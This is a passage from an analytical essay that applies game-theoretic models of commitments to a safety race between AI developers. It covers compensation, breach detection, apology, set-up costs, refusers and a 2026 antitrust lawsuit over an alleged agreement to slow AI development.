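The agreement also settles in advance who can be made to pay compensation. In models and experiments where anyone may punish anyone, some players punish those who cooperate, and this "antisocial punishment" can destroy cooperation. Under an agreement, only a player that accepted it and then defected can owe anything, so a player that keeps its word is safe. The speed penalties in the pledge model give the same protection, but imposing them can harm the victim further. A victim gains by claiming compensation, so its threat to do so is easy to believe.

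How large would compensation have to be in the AI race? The race papers don't use it, but the test for risk-dominance gives an answer. At a disaster risk of 0.6, a false pledger earns 61 a round against an honest signer that cannot punish, and the signer earns 0.6. If the cheat pays its partner an average of d a round, honest signers pass the test when

51 + 0.6 + d > 61 − d + 30.8,

so d must exceed about 20. Over the 67 rounds of such a race this comes to roughly 1,340, or 13% of the prize. It is twenty times the cost of the safety measures themselves, because what the honest developer really gave up was the lead.

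However, a developer that breaks the pledge and then suffers a disaster loses everything and can't pay compensation. At this level of risk, cheats have a 60% chance of disaster. If only the survivors pay, the compensation has to be two and a half times as large, or about a third of the prize. At the low-risk end of the dilemma zone, where cheating is more tempting, it has to be about half the prize, which would in effect restore the equal split that the cheat broke the pledge to avoid. The developers most likely to cause harm are also the least likely to be able to pay afterwards, which is a reason to secure the money before the race starts.

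### Breaches that go unnoticed

All of these calculations assume that the partner or the institution sees every breach. Han and colleagues briefly consider missed breaches in the 2013 paper. If a cheat has to pay only with probability q, the victim's average compensation is qδ, and the agreement holds as long as qδ is above the threshold that previously applied to δ. In the example with k = 1 and δ = 4, the agreement can therefore hold even if the system misses nearly three breaches in four.

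A larger penalty can therefore make up for poor detection, but only up to what the cheat can pay. In the race at a risk of 0.6, the required compensation was a third of the prize with perfect detection. If the partner discovers only one breach in three, the required compensation rises to the whole prize, and if detection is any worse, the winnings cannot cover it.

Mistaken findings weaken the deterrent as well. If an honest developer has to pay with probability e, keeping the promise lowers its expected payment by only (q − e)δ. In most of the cases above, a partner has a motive to allege breaches that didn't happen, because the victim of a breach earns more than it would have earned with an honest partner (3 instead of 1 in the cooperation game, and 71.5 instead of 51 in the race with cheap punishment). The models rule out false accusations by treating a breach as a plain fact, but real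 companies may disagree about whether a test was thorough enough. The risk of false accusations seems a better argument for an outside judge than the cost of punishing.

Detection matters more under a pledge than in the basic race game, where it cost a developer only one round's market income, because it now triggers a penalty that can make the cheat lose the race. Suppose a partner with the speed penalty that takes little to impose either catches the cheat in the first round or never does. At a disaster risk of 0.6, honest pledgers pass the test if they catch at least 31% of cheats. At a risk of 0.4, they need to catch about 54%, because the lower risk deters cheating less.

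A penalty can also fail because the cheating is detected too late. An undetected cheat moves at 1.5 and would finish after 67 rounds. If the partner finds out and, by round 36, imposes the penalty that slows its own progress less, it can still overtake and win. From round 37, the cheat's lead is large enough to win despite the penalty. A penalty that would be crushing at the start of the race is therefore nearly useless in the second half. An inspection after the product is finished would be too late, unless the penalty could apply to the prize itself.

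Even groups that take enforcement seriously leave many offences unpunished. Khan describes research by Mathew and Boyd among the Turkana, East African herders who have no central government but expect men who join a raid not to desert or show cowardice. An offender's age-mates punish him whether or not the offence harmed them, and in serious cases they tie him to a tree and beat him. At least one person was punished after 47% of the raids with reported desertion and 67% of those with reported cowardice. These figures cover only reported offences, so the value of q for all offences is probably lower.

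### Breaches nobody intended

A developer can also break a pledge by accident, for instance when one team skips a test because it believes another team has run it. The pledge model does not include accidents. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studies them in a repeated version of the cooperation game. The game lasts 10 rounds on average, with v = 2, k = 1, a set-up cost of 0.25 and compensation of 4. In each round, each player has a probability α of doing the opposite of what it intended. When a player defects, it pays the compensation and the agreement ends for the rest of the game.

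Small error rates end agreements quickly. An agreement survives a round only if neither player makes a mistake, so at an error rate of α = 0.1 it has an 81% chance of surviving each round and lasts an average of 3.7 rounds out of 10. At α = 0.01 it lasts about 8.5 rounds.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let players respond to a breach by cooperating unconditionally, defecting unconditionally, copying the partner's last move or doing the opposite of it. They also varied whether a pair stopped playing when one player refused the agreement, and whether it stopped when the agreement broke down. The most successful players proposed an agreement, cooperated while it lasted and defected in every round after it broke. This strategy did well even at high error rates. If a breach ended the game instead, proposers were competitive only at error rates below about 0.1. Defecting is at least as good as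 walking away, since a defector loses nothing and sometimes gains from a partner that still cooperates.

Cooperation was higher with this kind of retaliation than in the same game without agreements. It reached about 60% when players kept playing after both refusals and breaches. When agreements were not possible, the most common strategy at low error rates was to copy the partner's last move. An agreement itself encourages cooperation, so players have less need to be forgiving once it has failed.

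This result probably doesn't carry over to the AI race. A pledger that responded to a breach by playing UNSAFE would match the cheat's speed but remain half a step behind, and the cheat would take the prize. In a race, an effective response has to slow the cheat or take something from it.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player that has defected apologise by paying its partner an amount γ, after which the partner forgives it and the agreement continues. Whether this helps depends on the size of the payment. With γ = 0.5, a player that defects and apologises in every round earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 from a cooperating partner, more than the 1 it would earn by cooperating. Such players take over, and cooperation falls below its level under retaliation alone. With γ = 2, the same strategy earns 0.

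The apology therefore has to exceed k, the amount the defector saved. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues show that, without errors, this is the exact condition for honest proposers to be risk-dominant against cheats that propose agreements themselves. Against cheats that only accept others' proposals, the apology has to exceed k + 3ε/4, or about 1.19 with these values.

They also give an upper limit for the payment, the compensation δ. Honest players that apologise did best when the payment was between 1 and 4, but when α was 0.1 they remained the most common type up to a payment of about 7, well above δ. Beyond that, retaliation without apology took over again. A player may reasonably pay more to apologise than it would owe for a breach, since the apology also saves the rest of the agreement, which is worth up to 1 in each of the roughly nine remaining rounds.

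Free apologies, which amount to forgiving everything, helped only when the benefits of cooperation were large compared with its cost. In another version, each player chose how much to offer and how much to demand, and players that demanded more than they offered always did badly. The mechanism mattered most when errors were frequent.

In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues list accidents among the problems their race model doesn't yet handle, because a mistake could trigger lasting retaliation. They suggest apology and forgiveness as possible remedies. In the race, one accident can decide who wins. Suppose two conditional pledgers are level, one accidentally plays UNSAFE for a round, and the penalty lasts one round. The offender moves 1.5 steps in the first round and its partner moves 1. If the penalty stops the offender and slows its partner to 0.7 steps, the offender ends up 0.2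 of a step behind and loses the whole prize. If the penalty stops both, the offender finishes half a step ahead and wins. Neither outcome is a sensible response to one mistake. The offender could make an adequate apology by waiting until it had given up the half step it gained, plus a little more. An honest developer would lose little if its partner then waited for it, and a deliberate cheat would gain nothing by repeating the mistake.

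## What an agreement costs to set up

Penalties and compensation apply only to parties that have signed an agreement. Before anyone can keep or break a promise, the parties have to find each other, settle the terms and give up other options. The models represent this effort as one number, the set-up cost ε. In their 2013 work on agreements, Han and colleagues found that ε matters more than the size of the compensation.

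### When the proposer pays

In the model described earlier, the proposer pays ε to set up the agreement before the two players start the cooperation game, which has value v and cost k. When two proposers meet, only one pays, so each pays ε/2 on average.

Proposers compete with four other types. Defectors refuse every agreement, and a proposer doesn't play with a player who refuses. Fake committers accept, then defect and owe the compensation δ. Free-riders cooperate if the other player has paid to set up an agreement and defect otherwise, so two free-riders defect against each other. Plain cooperators cooperate with anyone and accept any agreement, but never propose one. The table gives the payoffs for v = 4, k = 1, a set-up cost of 1 and compensation of 4.

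| Rival | Proposer earns | Rival earns | Rival earns against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | v − k − ε/2 = 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | δ − k − ε = 2 | v − δ = 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider | v − k − ε = 2 | v − k = 3 | 0 |
| Plain cooperator | v − k − ε = 2 | v − k = 3 | v − k = 3 |

Free-riders put a ceiling on the set-up cost, because they get the full benefit of an agreement and never pay for one. Proposers pass the test for risk-dominance against them when

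(v − k − ε/2) + (v − k − ε) > v − k,

which reduces to ε < 2(v − k)/3, or 2 in the example. At ε = 2.5 the proposer's two payoffs add up to 2.25 and the free-rider's to 3. Free-riders then take over, and cooperation ends because nobody is left to propose anything. Defectors on their own would allow a set-up cost of up to 2(v − k), or 6.

Fake committers set the floor for the compensation. Proposers pass the test against them when

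(v − k − ε/2) + (δ − k − ε) > v − δ,

which gives δ > k + 3ε/4, or 1.75 in the example. The compensation has to cover what the honest player lost by cooperating, plus three-quarters of the cost of an agreement that turned out to be worthless.

No value of ε or δ keeps out plain cooperators, who do everything the proposers do except pay to set up the agreement. With the paper's values of 100 players and β = 0.1, and with ε = 1, a lone plain cooperator has a probability of about 0.06 of taking over a population of proposers. A lone defector then has a probability of about 0.10 of taking over the plain cooperators, and a lone proposer has a probability of about 0.04 of taking over the defectors. The population therefore cycles through the three strategies, and ε controls how often the cycle starts.

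Raising the compensation above its threshold has little effect, because only fake committers pay it, and at a compensation of δ = 4 a lone fake committer already has less than one chance in ten billion of taking over. In a recalculation from these payoffs, proposers make up the population about 56% of the time when δ = 4 and the set-up cost ε is 1. Doubling the compensation to 8 raises this to about 58%, while cutting the set-up cost to 0.1 raises it to about 86%.

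### Sharing the cost, or punishing instead

Han and colleagues then let a proposer ask the other player to pay half. A player that refuses to share gets no agreement and no game. Free-riders that refuse therefore earn nothing from proposers, and free-riders that agree to share pay as much as the proposer does. Against the sharing kind, the test becomes

2(v − k − ε/2) > v − k − ε/2,

which holds whenever ε < 2(v − k). The limit triples, from 2 to 6 in the example. A fake committer that agrees to share also loses ε/2, so the test against it becomes

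(v − k − ε/2) + (δ − k − ε/2) > v − δ − ε/2,

and the compensation only has to exceed k + ε/4. At ε = 1 that is 1.25 instead of 1.75.

At ε = 5.5, two players who share the cost earn 0.25 each, compared with 3 if they could have cooperated without an agreement. The test shows that proposers can still displace defectors, who earn nothing, but the cost of the agreement cancels nearly all of its benefit, so the higher limit does not imply a gain in welfare.

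Asking others to share the cost also drives away some players who would have cooperated if someone else had paid. When agreements cost almost nothing, Han and colleagues found that proposers who paid the whole cost did slightly better than those who asked for half. They suggest that paying in full might also improve a player's reputation, an effect their model leaves out.

Costly punishment without an agreement does better than proposing one when ε and δ are both large and proposers pay the full setup cost. A punisher cooperates with everybody and, when the other player defects, pays ε to reduce that player's payoff by δ. It passes the test against defectors when δ > 2k + ε. At ε = 2.5 and k = 1, a punishment above 4.5 is enough, whereas no amount of compensation is enough for proposers, because free-riders keep their agreements and never owe any. Punishers can punish free-riders, who defect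 when nobody has proposed an agreement. Punishers also pay only when they meet somebody who defects, while proposers pay even when everyone cooperates.

### The set-up cost in the race

Han and colleagues carried ε over into the race game as a cost per round but didn't study it. Their captions don't give its value, and no figure shows what happens when it changes.

The earlier test of conditional pledgers against open risk-takers shows how large it can be. If signers pay only when the agreement stands, conditional pledgers pass when

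(51 − ε) + 77p > 77p + 77p,

so ε must be below 51 − 77p. This is exactly what each developer gains when both play SAFE instead of UNSAFE. If signers pay even when the other developer refuses, ε comes off both terms on the left and the limit halves.

| Disaster risk | Highest ε if signers pay only when the agreement stands | Highest ε if they pay even when refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
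| 0.45 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.60 | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.75 | 31.8 | 15.9 |

At a risk of 0.6, an agreement can still work with a set-up cost of up to twenty times the cost of the safety measures themselves, or about a fifth of the prize over 100 rounds. At 0.35, it works only if the set-up cost is close to zero. As set-up costs rise, agreements therefore fail first at the low end of the dilemma zone. With a set-up cost of 10 a round, pledges prevail only at risks above 0.47, compared with 0.34 when signing is free. The threshold rises to 0.60 if refused proposals cost just as much.

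The set-up cost, ε, doesn't change how large the penalty for cheating has to be. False pledgers sign agreements with honest developers and with each other, so they pay ε every time, as honest signers do, and it cancels out when the two strategies are compared. In the 2013 model, fake committers never propose agreements and so never pay the full cost, which is why ε appears in the threshold for the compensation.

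Paying for refused proposals hinders the spread of pledges more than the halved limit suggests, because the first signers meet almost nobody who accepts. With β = 0.1 and a risk of 0.6, a lone conditional pledger's chance of taking over a population of open risk-takers drops from about 0.10 to about 0.05 if it has to pay 1 a round even when refused. At 5 a round, half the limit in the table, the chance is about 0.0001. Pledges would still be stable once most developers had adopted them, but would take far longer to get started.

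### Technology choices and longer agreements

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms in the same market that choose between a more profitable technology and a less profitable one. They do best by choosing different technologies, because competition cuts the benefit to each if both choose the same one, but neither wants the less profitable one. The firm that gets the better technology therefore has to compensate the other. In the deal that the paper calls fair, both firms end up with the same payoff after the set-up cost is deducted.

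In one of the two games in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, the later model of technology choice, a firm earns 5 if it alone has the better technology, 1 if it alone has the poorer one and 2 if both have the better one. An agreement to choose different technologies gives each firm 3 before the set-up cost, ε, which they split. With ε = 1, the value in the paper, each firm is left with 2.5, and with ε = 2 the firms gain nothing from the agreement. The highest worthwhile set-up cost also depends on how hard the firms compete. If two firms with the better technology each kept 60% of its benefit instead of half, they would earn 2.6 each without an agreement, and an agreement could cost no more than 0.8.

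Ogbo and colleagues conclude that here, as in cooperation games, the benefit has to justify the set-up cost. Their fair deal automatically splits that cost between the two firms. With a set-up cost of ε = 1, a proposer that takes the better technology pays the other firm 1.5 instead of 2, and one that takes the poorer technology receives 2.5 instead of 2. Either way, the proposer recovers half the set-up cost.

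In the later model, a third party arranges the agreement, the two signers split ε, and an institution with a limited budget can reward firms for joining. In the game described above, coordination fell steadily as the share of the budget spent on joining rewards rose, and came close to zero when most of the money went there. A firm that signs and then ignores the agreement still collects the joining reward, so the subsidy makes signing cheaper without making compliance more attractive. Overall, the paper recommends dividing the budget between participation and compliance.

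An agreement that lasts can spread its cost over many encounters. The 2013 model covers a single encounter, and Han and colleagues left longer agreements to later work. If one payment covers every round, then with v = 4 and k = 1, a proposer that pays alone could spend up to 20 on an agreement lasting ten rounds, compared with 2 for a single round. The limit is lower if the agreement ends early. In the repeated game with accidental breaches described earlier, agreements lasted an average of 3.7 rounds at an error rate of one in ten, which would lower the limit to about 7. In the race, a one-off payment of up to about 2,000 at the start would be equivalent to 20 a round.

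A long agreement may also rule out more opportunities, since commitments often exclude one another, as Han and colleagues point out. They add that players who can infer each other's intentions from past dealings may not need a costly agreement.

### Antitrust law as a set-up cost

The most visible difficulty in setting up an agreement between AI companies is legal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the US law firm Holland & Knight, a joint promise to slow AI development can look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for such a slowdown in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair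 suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that the delay makes their subscriptions less valuable. Much of their evidence is public statements by the companies' leaders. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint uses Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and the reply by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company wouldn't wait for one.

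According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The statement comes close to describing the dilemma zone, and the plaintiffs use it to argue that the coordination had begun months before the essay.

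The plaintiffs object to the alleged agreement, not to a company slowing down on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or exemptions. A safety policy a company publishes by itself avoids this legal cost, but it doesn't count as a commitment in the models.

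The race game also leaves out customers, and its market benefit b is the same however fast the developers go. In the model, slower progress therefore harms only the developers. A court hearing the lawsuit would presumably want to know what customers lose from slower progress and what they would lose in a disaster.

People who know the law disagree about how large the legal burden is. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. The three are also working on an industry standards body, according to a report cited in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley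 Woodward, who now leads the division, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks.

These assurances fit the sharing of safety information better than a pledge to slow down. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq notes that this doesn't necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In the race game, a promise to take every precaution is also a promise to go slower, and an agreed penalty that slows a rival further would probably be even harder to defend under antitrust law.

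Real precautions may not always cause much delay. An agreement to share test results or admit outside evaluators would probably have a smaller legal cost than one about release dates, but it would do less to stop a careful developer from losing the lead.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the two together could protect the largest firms from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar objection. ε doesn't include this harm to outsiders. A waiver would make an agreement easier for its members to set up, but if it also helped them shut out rivals, the agreement's overall benefit would be smaller than their gains.

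Amodei's waiver would cover certain conversations, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Existing law protects companies less than either would, since the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. The firm's guide also lists trade secrets, liability, export controls and duties to shareholders among the matters a pacing agreement would have to deal with. Some of the expense is one-off and could be spread over a long agreement, but the risk of being sued lasts as long as the agreement does.

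The question was still open in November 2026. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), dated 8 November, lists the case as a new lawsuit. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The government may answer part of that question. The Justice Department and the FTC were already revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors when the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) discussed them in July, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance as well.

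Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, through what it calls a business review. This would reduce the uncertainty, but somebody would first have to work out detailed terms and show them to the government, possibly before knowing whether every rival would sign. A developer that did so and was then turned down would have paid for an agreement it never got. This is the case where the race can support only half the set-up cost.

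## Developers that refuse to sign

A developer that refuses to sign an agreement is harder to deal with than one that signs and cheats, because the signers have no right to penalise it and can only change their own behaviour. Heavier penalties for cheating may even do harm by giving a developer that intends to take risks another reason not to sign.

### Walking away

In Han and colleagues' 2013 cooperation game, a proposer can walk away from anyone who refuses the proposed agreement, and both then get nothing. Walking away works because a defector can gain only from its partner. With v = 4, a defector gets 4 from a cooperator who plays and 0 from one who leaves.

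In the AI race the money comes from customers, who will still be there if one developer drops out. A careful developer that stops competing with a refuser therefore slightly raises the refuser's earnings. At a disaster risk of 0.6, the refuser earns about 62 a round alone instead of 61, and the careful developer earns nothing instead of 0.6.

Letting people stay out of a joint project can increase cooperation if those who stay out also give up its benefits. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) models a joint project for groups of up to five. Joining costs 0.5, each contribution of 1 produces 3 for the other members to share, and an institution fines members who don't contribute. If everybody has to take part, fines between 0.2 and 1 per member can leave the population stuck with nobody contributing. If players may stay out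 and earn zero, the same fines eventually lead to full contribution from any starting point. This is because members of a group in which nobody contributes lose money and leave, and the few who later try again with partners who contribute do well.

Developers in the race have no such reason to leave. Two developers that both play UNSAFE still earn 7.7 each per round at a disaster risk of 0.9, because ruin has a payoff of zero in the model, the same as never entering.

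### Racing unsafely against a refuser

In the pledge model, signers play UNSAFE against any developer that refuses to sign, so the refuser has no chance to outrun a careful rival. But developers in that model race in pairs, so a signer can play SAFE against one rival and UNSAFE against another. A company that builds one product for one market has to choose a single speed against all its rivals.

In this illustration, which is not taken from any of the papers, three developers compete for the same prize and market. Developers A and B are willing to sign a safety pledge, and C is not. The example uses the usual values of the race game and a disaster risk of 0.6.

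| What happens | A and B each earn | C earns |
|---|---|---|
| C signs after all, and everyone plays SAFE | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| C refuses and plays UNSAFE, A and B play SAFE | 0.1 | 60.7 |
| C refuses, and everyone plays UNSAFE | 20.5 | 20.5 |

If A and B promise to play SAFE whatever C does, C nearly doubles its income by refusing. If their promise depends on C's signature, refusing lowers C's income by about 13 a round. Their threat to race is believable because A and B earn more by racing once C has refused. Some companies' safety policies contain a similar condition about rivals.

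A and B can't carry out their threat to race without giving up the agreement between themselves. Suppose C believes the risk is only 0.2. It then expects a payoff of 41 a round from an open race and 33.7 from a safe one, so it refuses to sign. A and B, who still believe the risk is 0.6, respond by racing too. If A and B are right about the risk and disasters strike independently, the chance that at least one of the three is ruined is 94%. The most optimistic developer has in effect decided how all three behave, and adding more developers makes it more likely that one of them is that optimistic.

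### Cancelling the project or restricting the refuser

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, study refusal in groups using the public goods game, in which each of N players may contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor m, and all N players share it equally whether or not they contributed. When m is smaller than N, a player gets back less than 1 from its own contribution, so each player does better by not contributing.

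Before the game, some players propose an agreement to contribute, and they share its set-up cost ε. Anyone who signs and then doesn't contribute owes compensation. If any player refuses to sign, proposers using AVOID cancel the project and everyone gets nothing, while those using RESTRICT go ahead and pay an extra cost to limit each refuser to a fraction ψ of a full share.

With five players, m = 3 and one refuser, the four contributions of 1 each grow to 12. If all five share this equally, the refuser gets 2.4 and each contributor is left with 1.4 after its contribution. Under AVOID, everyone gets 0. Under RESTRICT with ψ = 0.25, the refuser gets 0.7 and each contributor gets 2.8. After its contribution and its part of the costs (0.25 to set up the agreement and 0.5 to restrict the refuser), each contributor is left with 1.6. The contributors gain from the restriction because they divide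 what the refuser loses.

With these values, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts found that proposers made up the population 64% of the time under AVOID. Under RESTRICT, they did so 70% of the time when refusers received a quarter of a full share, but only 36% of the time when refusers received half, and refusers then prevailed 50% of the time. Under the condition the paper derives, the two strategies break even when refusers receive about a third of a share. If refusers receive more than that, cancelling the agreement works better.

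RESTRICT compares better with cancelling as groups grow. If one player in ten refuses, a signer in a group of five finds four willing partners 66% of the time, but a signer in a group of twenty finds nineteen only 14% of the time. Cancelling therefore wastes more good projects in larger groups, while the cost of restricting refusers is spread over more signers. Even a perfect restriction, which leaves refusers with nothing, beats cancelling only if its total cost is below about 3.3 in a group of five or about 10 in a group of twenty. The leak that RESTRICT can tolerate also grows, from about a third of a share to about two-fifths.

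Doubling the set-up cost to 0.5 lowers the share of AVOID from 64% to 49%. When the set-up cost is high, AVOID loses to free-riders who sign but never propose, and RESTRICT loses to refusers. RESTRICT players pay for the agreement even in groups that contain a refuser. The paper says that larger groups can bear higher set-up costs under AVOID, and its simulations show this at the upper end of the range. It partly attributes this to a rise with N in the limit set by free-riders, (m − 1)/H_N, but that limit falls from 0.88 for five players to 0.56 for twenty, so something else must explain the simulations.

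In the three-developer illustration, C would prefer to sign if refusing left it with less than about 55% of its 60.7 a round. A and B would prefer staying SAFE to joining the race only if C kept no more than about a third of the 60.7 and the rest went to them. Developers can't redirect a competitor's revenue by themselves, but governments that buy only from signatories could redirect some of it, and so could suppliers of computing power. If the signers organised the exclusion themselves, they would face the antitrust problem described earlier, probably in a worse form.

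*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012) studies contributors who exclude free-riders after seeing what they did. RESTRICT instead acts before the game, based only on the refusal. Han and colleagues suggest that this suits resources that run out with use, because excluding someone later would recover nothing. A prize that goes to whoever finishes first is one such resource.

### How many have to sign

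Signers can set a minimum number of participants instead of cancelling at the first refusal or going ahead regardless. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts model proposers who contribute only if at least F of the N players, including the proposers, have signed. They note that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed 11 ratifications to enter into force and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55, while a convention on the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by every negotiating party.

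A high threshold lets a single refuser block the project, and a low one lets refusers profit from it. The paper's test for risk-dominance against refusers requires

m + F ≥ N + 1.

The test compares signers and refusers across every possible mix of the two. A signer contributes 1 in each mix where the agreement goes ahead, from F signers up to N, for a total of N − F + 1. Only signers can belong to a group in which everybody signed, and such a group returns m to each member, so m must be at least N − F + 1.

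With five players and any positive set-up cost, the minimum number of signers is three at m = 4, four at m = 3 and five at m = 2, so a less productive project needs more signers. Simulations with groups of five followed the same pattern. In them, a higher set-up cost also raised the best threshold, while the size of the compensation hardly affected it. Cooperation prevailed more than half the time only when the set-up cost was below roughly 0.25 to 0.3, or about a quarter of a player's contribution.

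Han and colleagues also modeled agreements that last several rounds. They gave proposers another threshold, the minimum number of members who must keep contributing. If fewer contribute, the proposers end the agreement and claim compensation. At m = 3, proposers could tolerate some members breaking their word if the agreement lasted fewer than about ten rounds. Beyond forty rounds, they had to insist on four contributors out of five, the same number they needed to start the agreement.

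In the three-developer race, a threshold of two signatures would be counterproductive, because the agreement would come into force, A and B would play SAFE, and C would collect its 60.7 a round.

The economist Scott Barrett has made a related argument about environmental treaties. No authority can enforce a treaty on governments, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. Treaties that meet this condition have few members or require little of them. The public goods game shows why. With five players and m = 3, each contribution returns 0.6 to everyone. One contributor alone loses 0.4, while two gain 0.2 each, so neither of the two wants to leave. If a third joins, any one of the three can leave and get 1.2 instead of 0.8, because the other two will keep contributing. The agreement therefore stops at two members, who gain 0.2 each, whereas full cooperation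 would give everyone 2. At m = 1.5, contributors gain only if there are at least four of them, so the agreement covers nearly everyone, but full cooperation would be worth only 0.5 each.

An agreement is harder to sustain under imitation than under Barrett's test. Neither of the two members would gain by leaving, but the three outsiders earn 1.2 each while the members earn 0.2, so players who copy whoever earns more will copy the outsiders.

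Requiring all five players to sign would remove the temptation to stay out, provided that the other four really would cancel the agreement if one refused. But those four would earn 1.4 each by going ahead without the fifth, so a refuser has good reason to expect them to do so. In the AI race, by contrast, developers that have promised to play UNSAFE if a rival refuses would lose money by playing SAFE instead, so a demand that everyone sign is easier to believe than it is in a treaty about a shared resource.

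Players in these models meet at random, but *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) places them on a network, where they play with their neighbours. Conditional signers do well there if they cluster, because they cooperate among themselves and defect when refusers break up the agreement. The model also includes another type of refuser, which contributes when no agreement stands and defects when one does. These refusers can enter a cluster of conditional signers if the minimum number of signers is low enough for the agreement to stand without them. When the minimum is three, conditional signers and these refusers can each exploit the other.

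### Small groups and a shared danger

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2022), the philosophers Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni apply an evolutionary model to voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. Nobody enforces the guidelines, and whether they spread depends on imitation and chance. They conclude that cooperation is most likely in small groups, when following the norm requires little sacrifice and members believe the risk of failure is high.

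The effect of group size can be seen in a simple game where a group escapes a common disaster only if at least half of its members follow the norm. A member's own choice matters only when the others fall exactly one short. If each of the others complies with a probability of one half, this happens 37.5% of the time in a group of four and 17.6% of the time in a group of twenty. If the disaster would strike with a probability of 0.9 and destroy all of the members' wealth, complying is worthwhile when it costs less than 34% of a member's wealth in the small group and less than 16% in the large one. At a perceived risk of 0.1, complying is worthwhile in the small group only if it costs less than 4%.

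This advice is compatible with the finding that RESTRICT does better in larger groups, because RESTRICT players can penalize refusers and share the burden of doing so among more members as the group grows. Without a way to penalize refusers, a larger group only gives each member more reason to think its own choice won't matter. The race between AI developers currently looks closer to this situation.

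In the race game, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, so a refuser has no reason to worry about how others behave. If developers believed that one company's disaster could ruin them all, a refuser would also have something to lose from an open race. Perceived risk matters in both settings, and it is probably easier to change than the number of leading companies.

### Members that wait to be asked, and paying developers to join

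In the models so far, free-riders who cooperate only when somebody else proposes an agreement have been purely a burden. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) call these players acceptors and, in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, found a case in which agreements depend on them.

Unlike the method used in the race papers, theirs allows several strategies to persist side by side in a population of 1,000. They compared proposers who pay the set-up cost only after the other player accepts with proposers who pay in advance. In single encounters, proposers and acceptors settled into a stable mixture in both cases. With v = 2, k = 1 and a set-up cost of 0.25, their formulas give about 86% proposers when they pay after acceptance and 75% when they pay in advance.

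Without acceptors in the model, proposers who paid only after acceptance took over the whole population and did slightly better than before. Proposers who paid in advance disappeared, and refusers took over. A lone proposer who pays in advance loses 0.25 in every encounter with a refuser, so proposing can't spread. Acceptors can become more common among refusers by chance, because the two earn the same when nobody proposes. Once acceptors make up more than a quarter of the population, proposers do better than refusers.

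In encounters that lasted ten rounds on average, the result was the opposite. The set-up cost mattered less, proposers could sustain cooperation alone, and acceptors only reduced it. Acceptors were also the ones who exploited apologies that cost too little. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues conclude that agreements should admit members who pay nothing only if the agreement is short and nobody can tell beforehand who will join. A pledge between AI companies might meet these conditions early on, when one company has to draft terms and take legal advice before it knows whether anyone will sign. Later, admitting members who pay nothing would do more harm than good.

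An institution can also pay developers to join, as in the model of technology choice, and in the race this can work where penalties can't. Suppose that the disaster risk is 0.6 and that signers pay a set-up cost of 15 a round even when others refuse. That cost is above the limit of about 10 worked out earlier, so refusers win however heavy the penalties are. A subsidy of 5 a round to each signer would be enough to change this. Over 100 rounds it comes to 500, or 5% of the prize.

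False pledgers could also collect the subsidy. An institution could prevent this by paying signers only after checking that they kept the agreement, but a company that needs the money for its initial costs would then have to wait for it.

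## Pledges compared with rules that bind everyone

Developers' freedom to refuse a pledge causes problems for those who sign, but Han and colleagues consider it the main advantage of pledges. Their paper compares pledges with the blanket sanction, which applies to signers and non-signers alike. They describe pledges in the title as "an escape from over-regulation", and by over-regulation they mean only the suppression of UNSAFE conduct in the low-risk zone, where developers earn more on average if they all take risks.

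### Four regimes at three levels of risk

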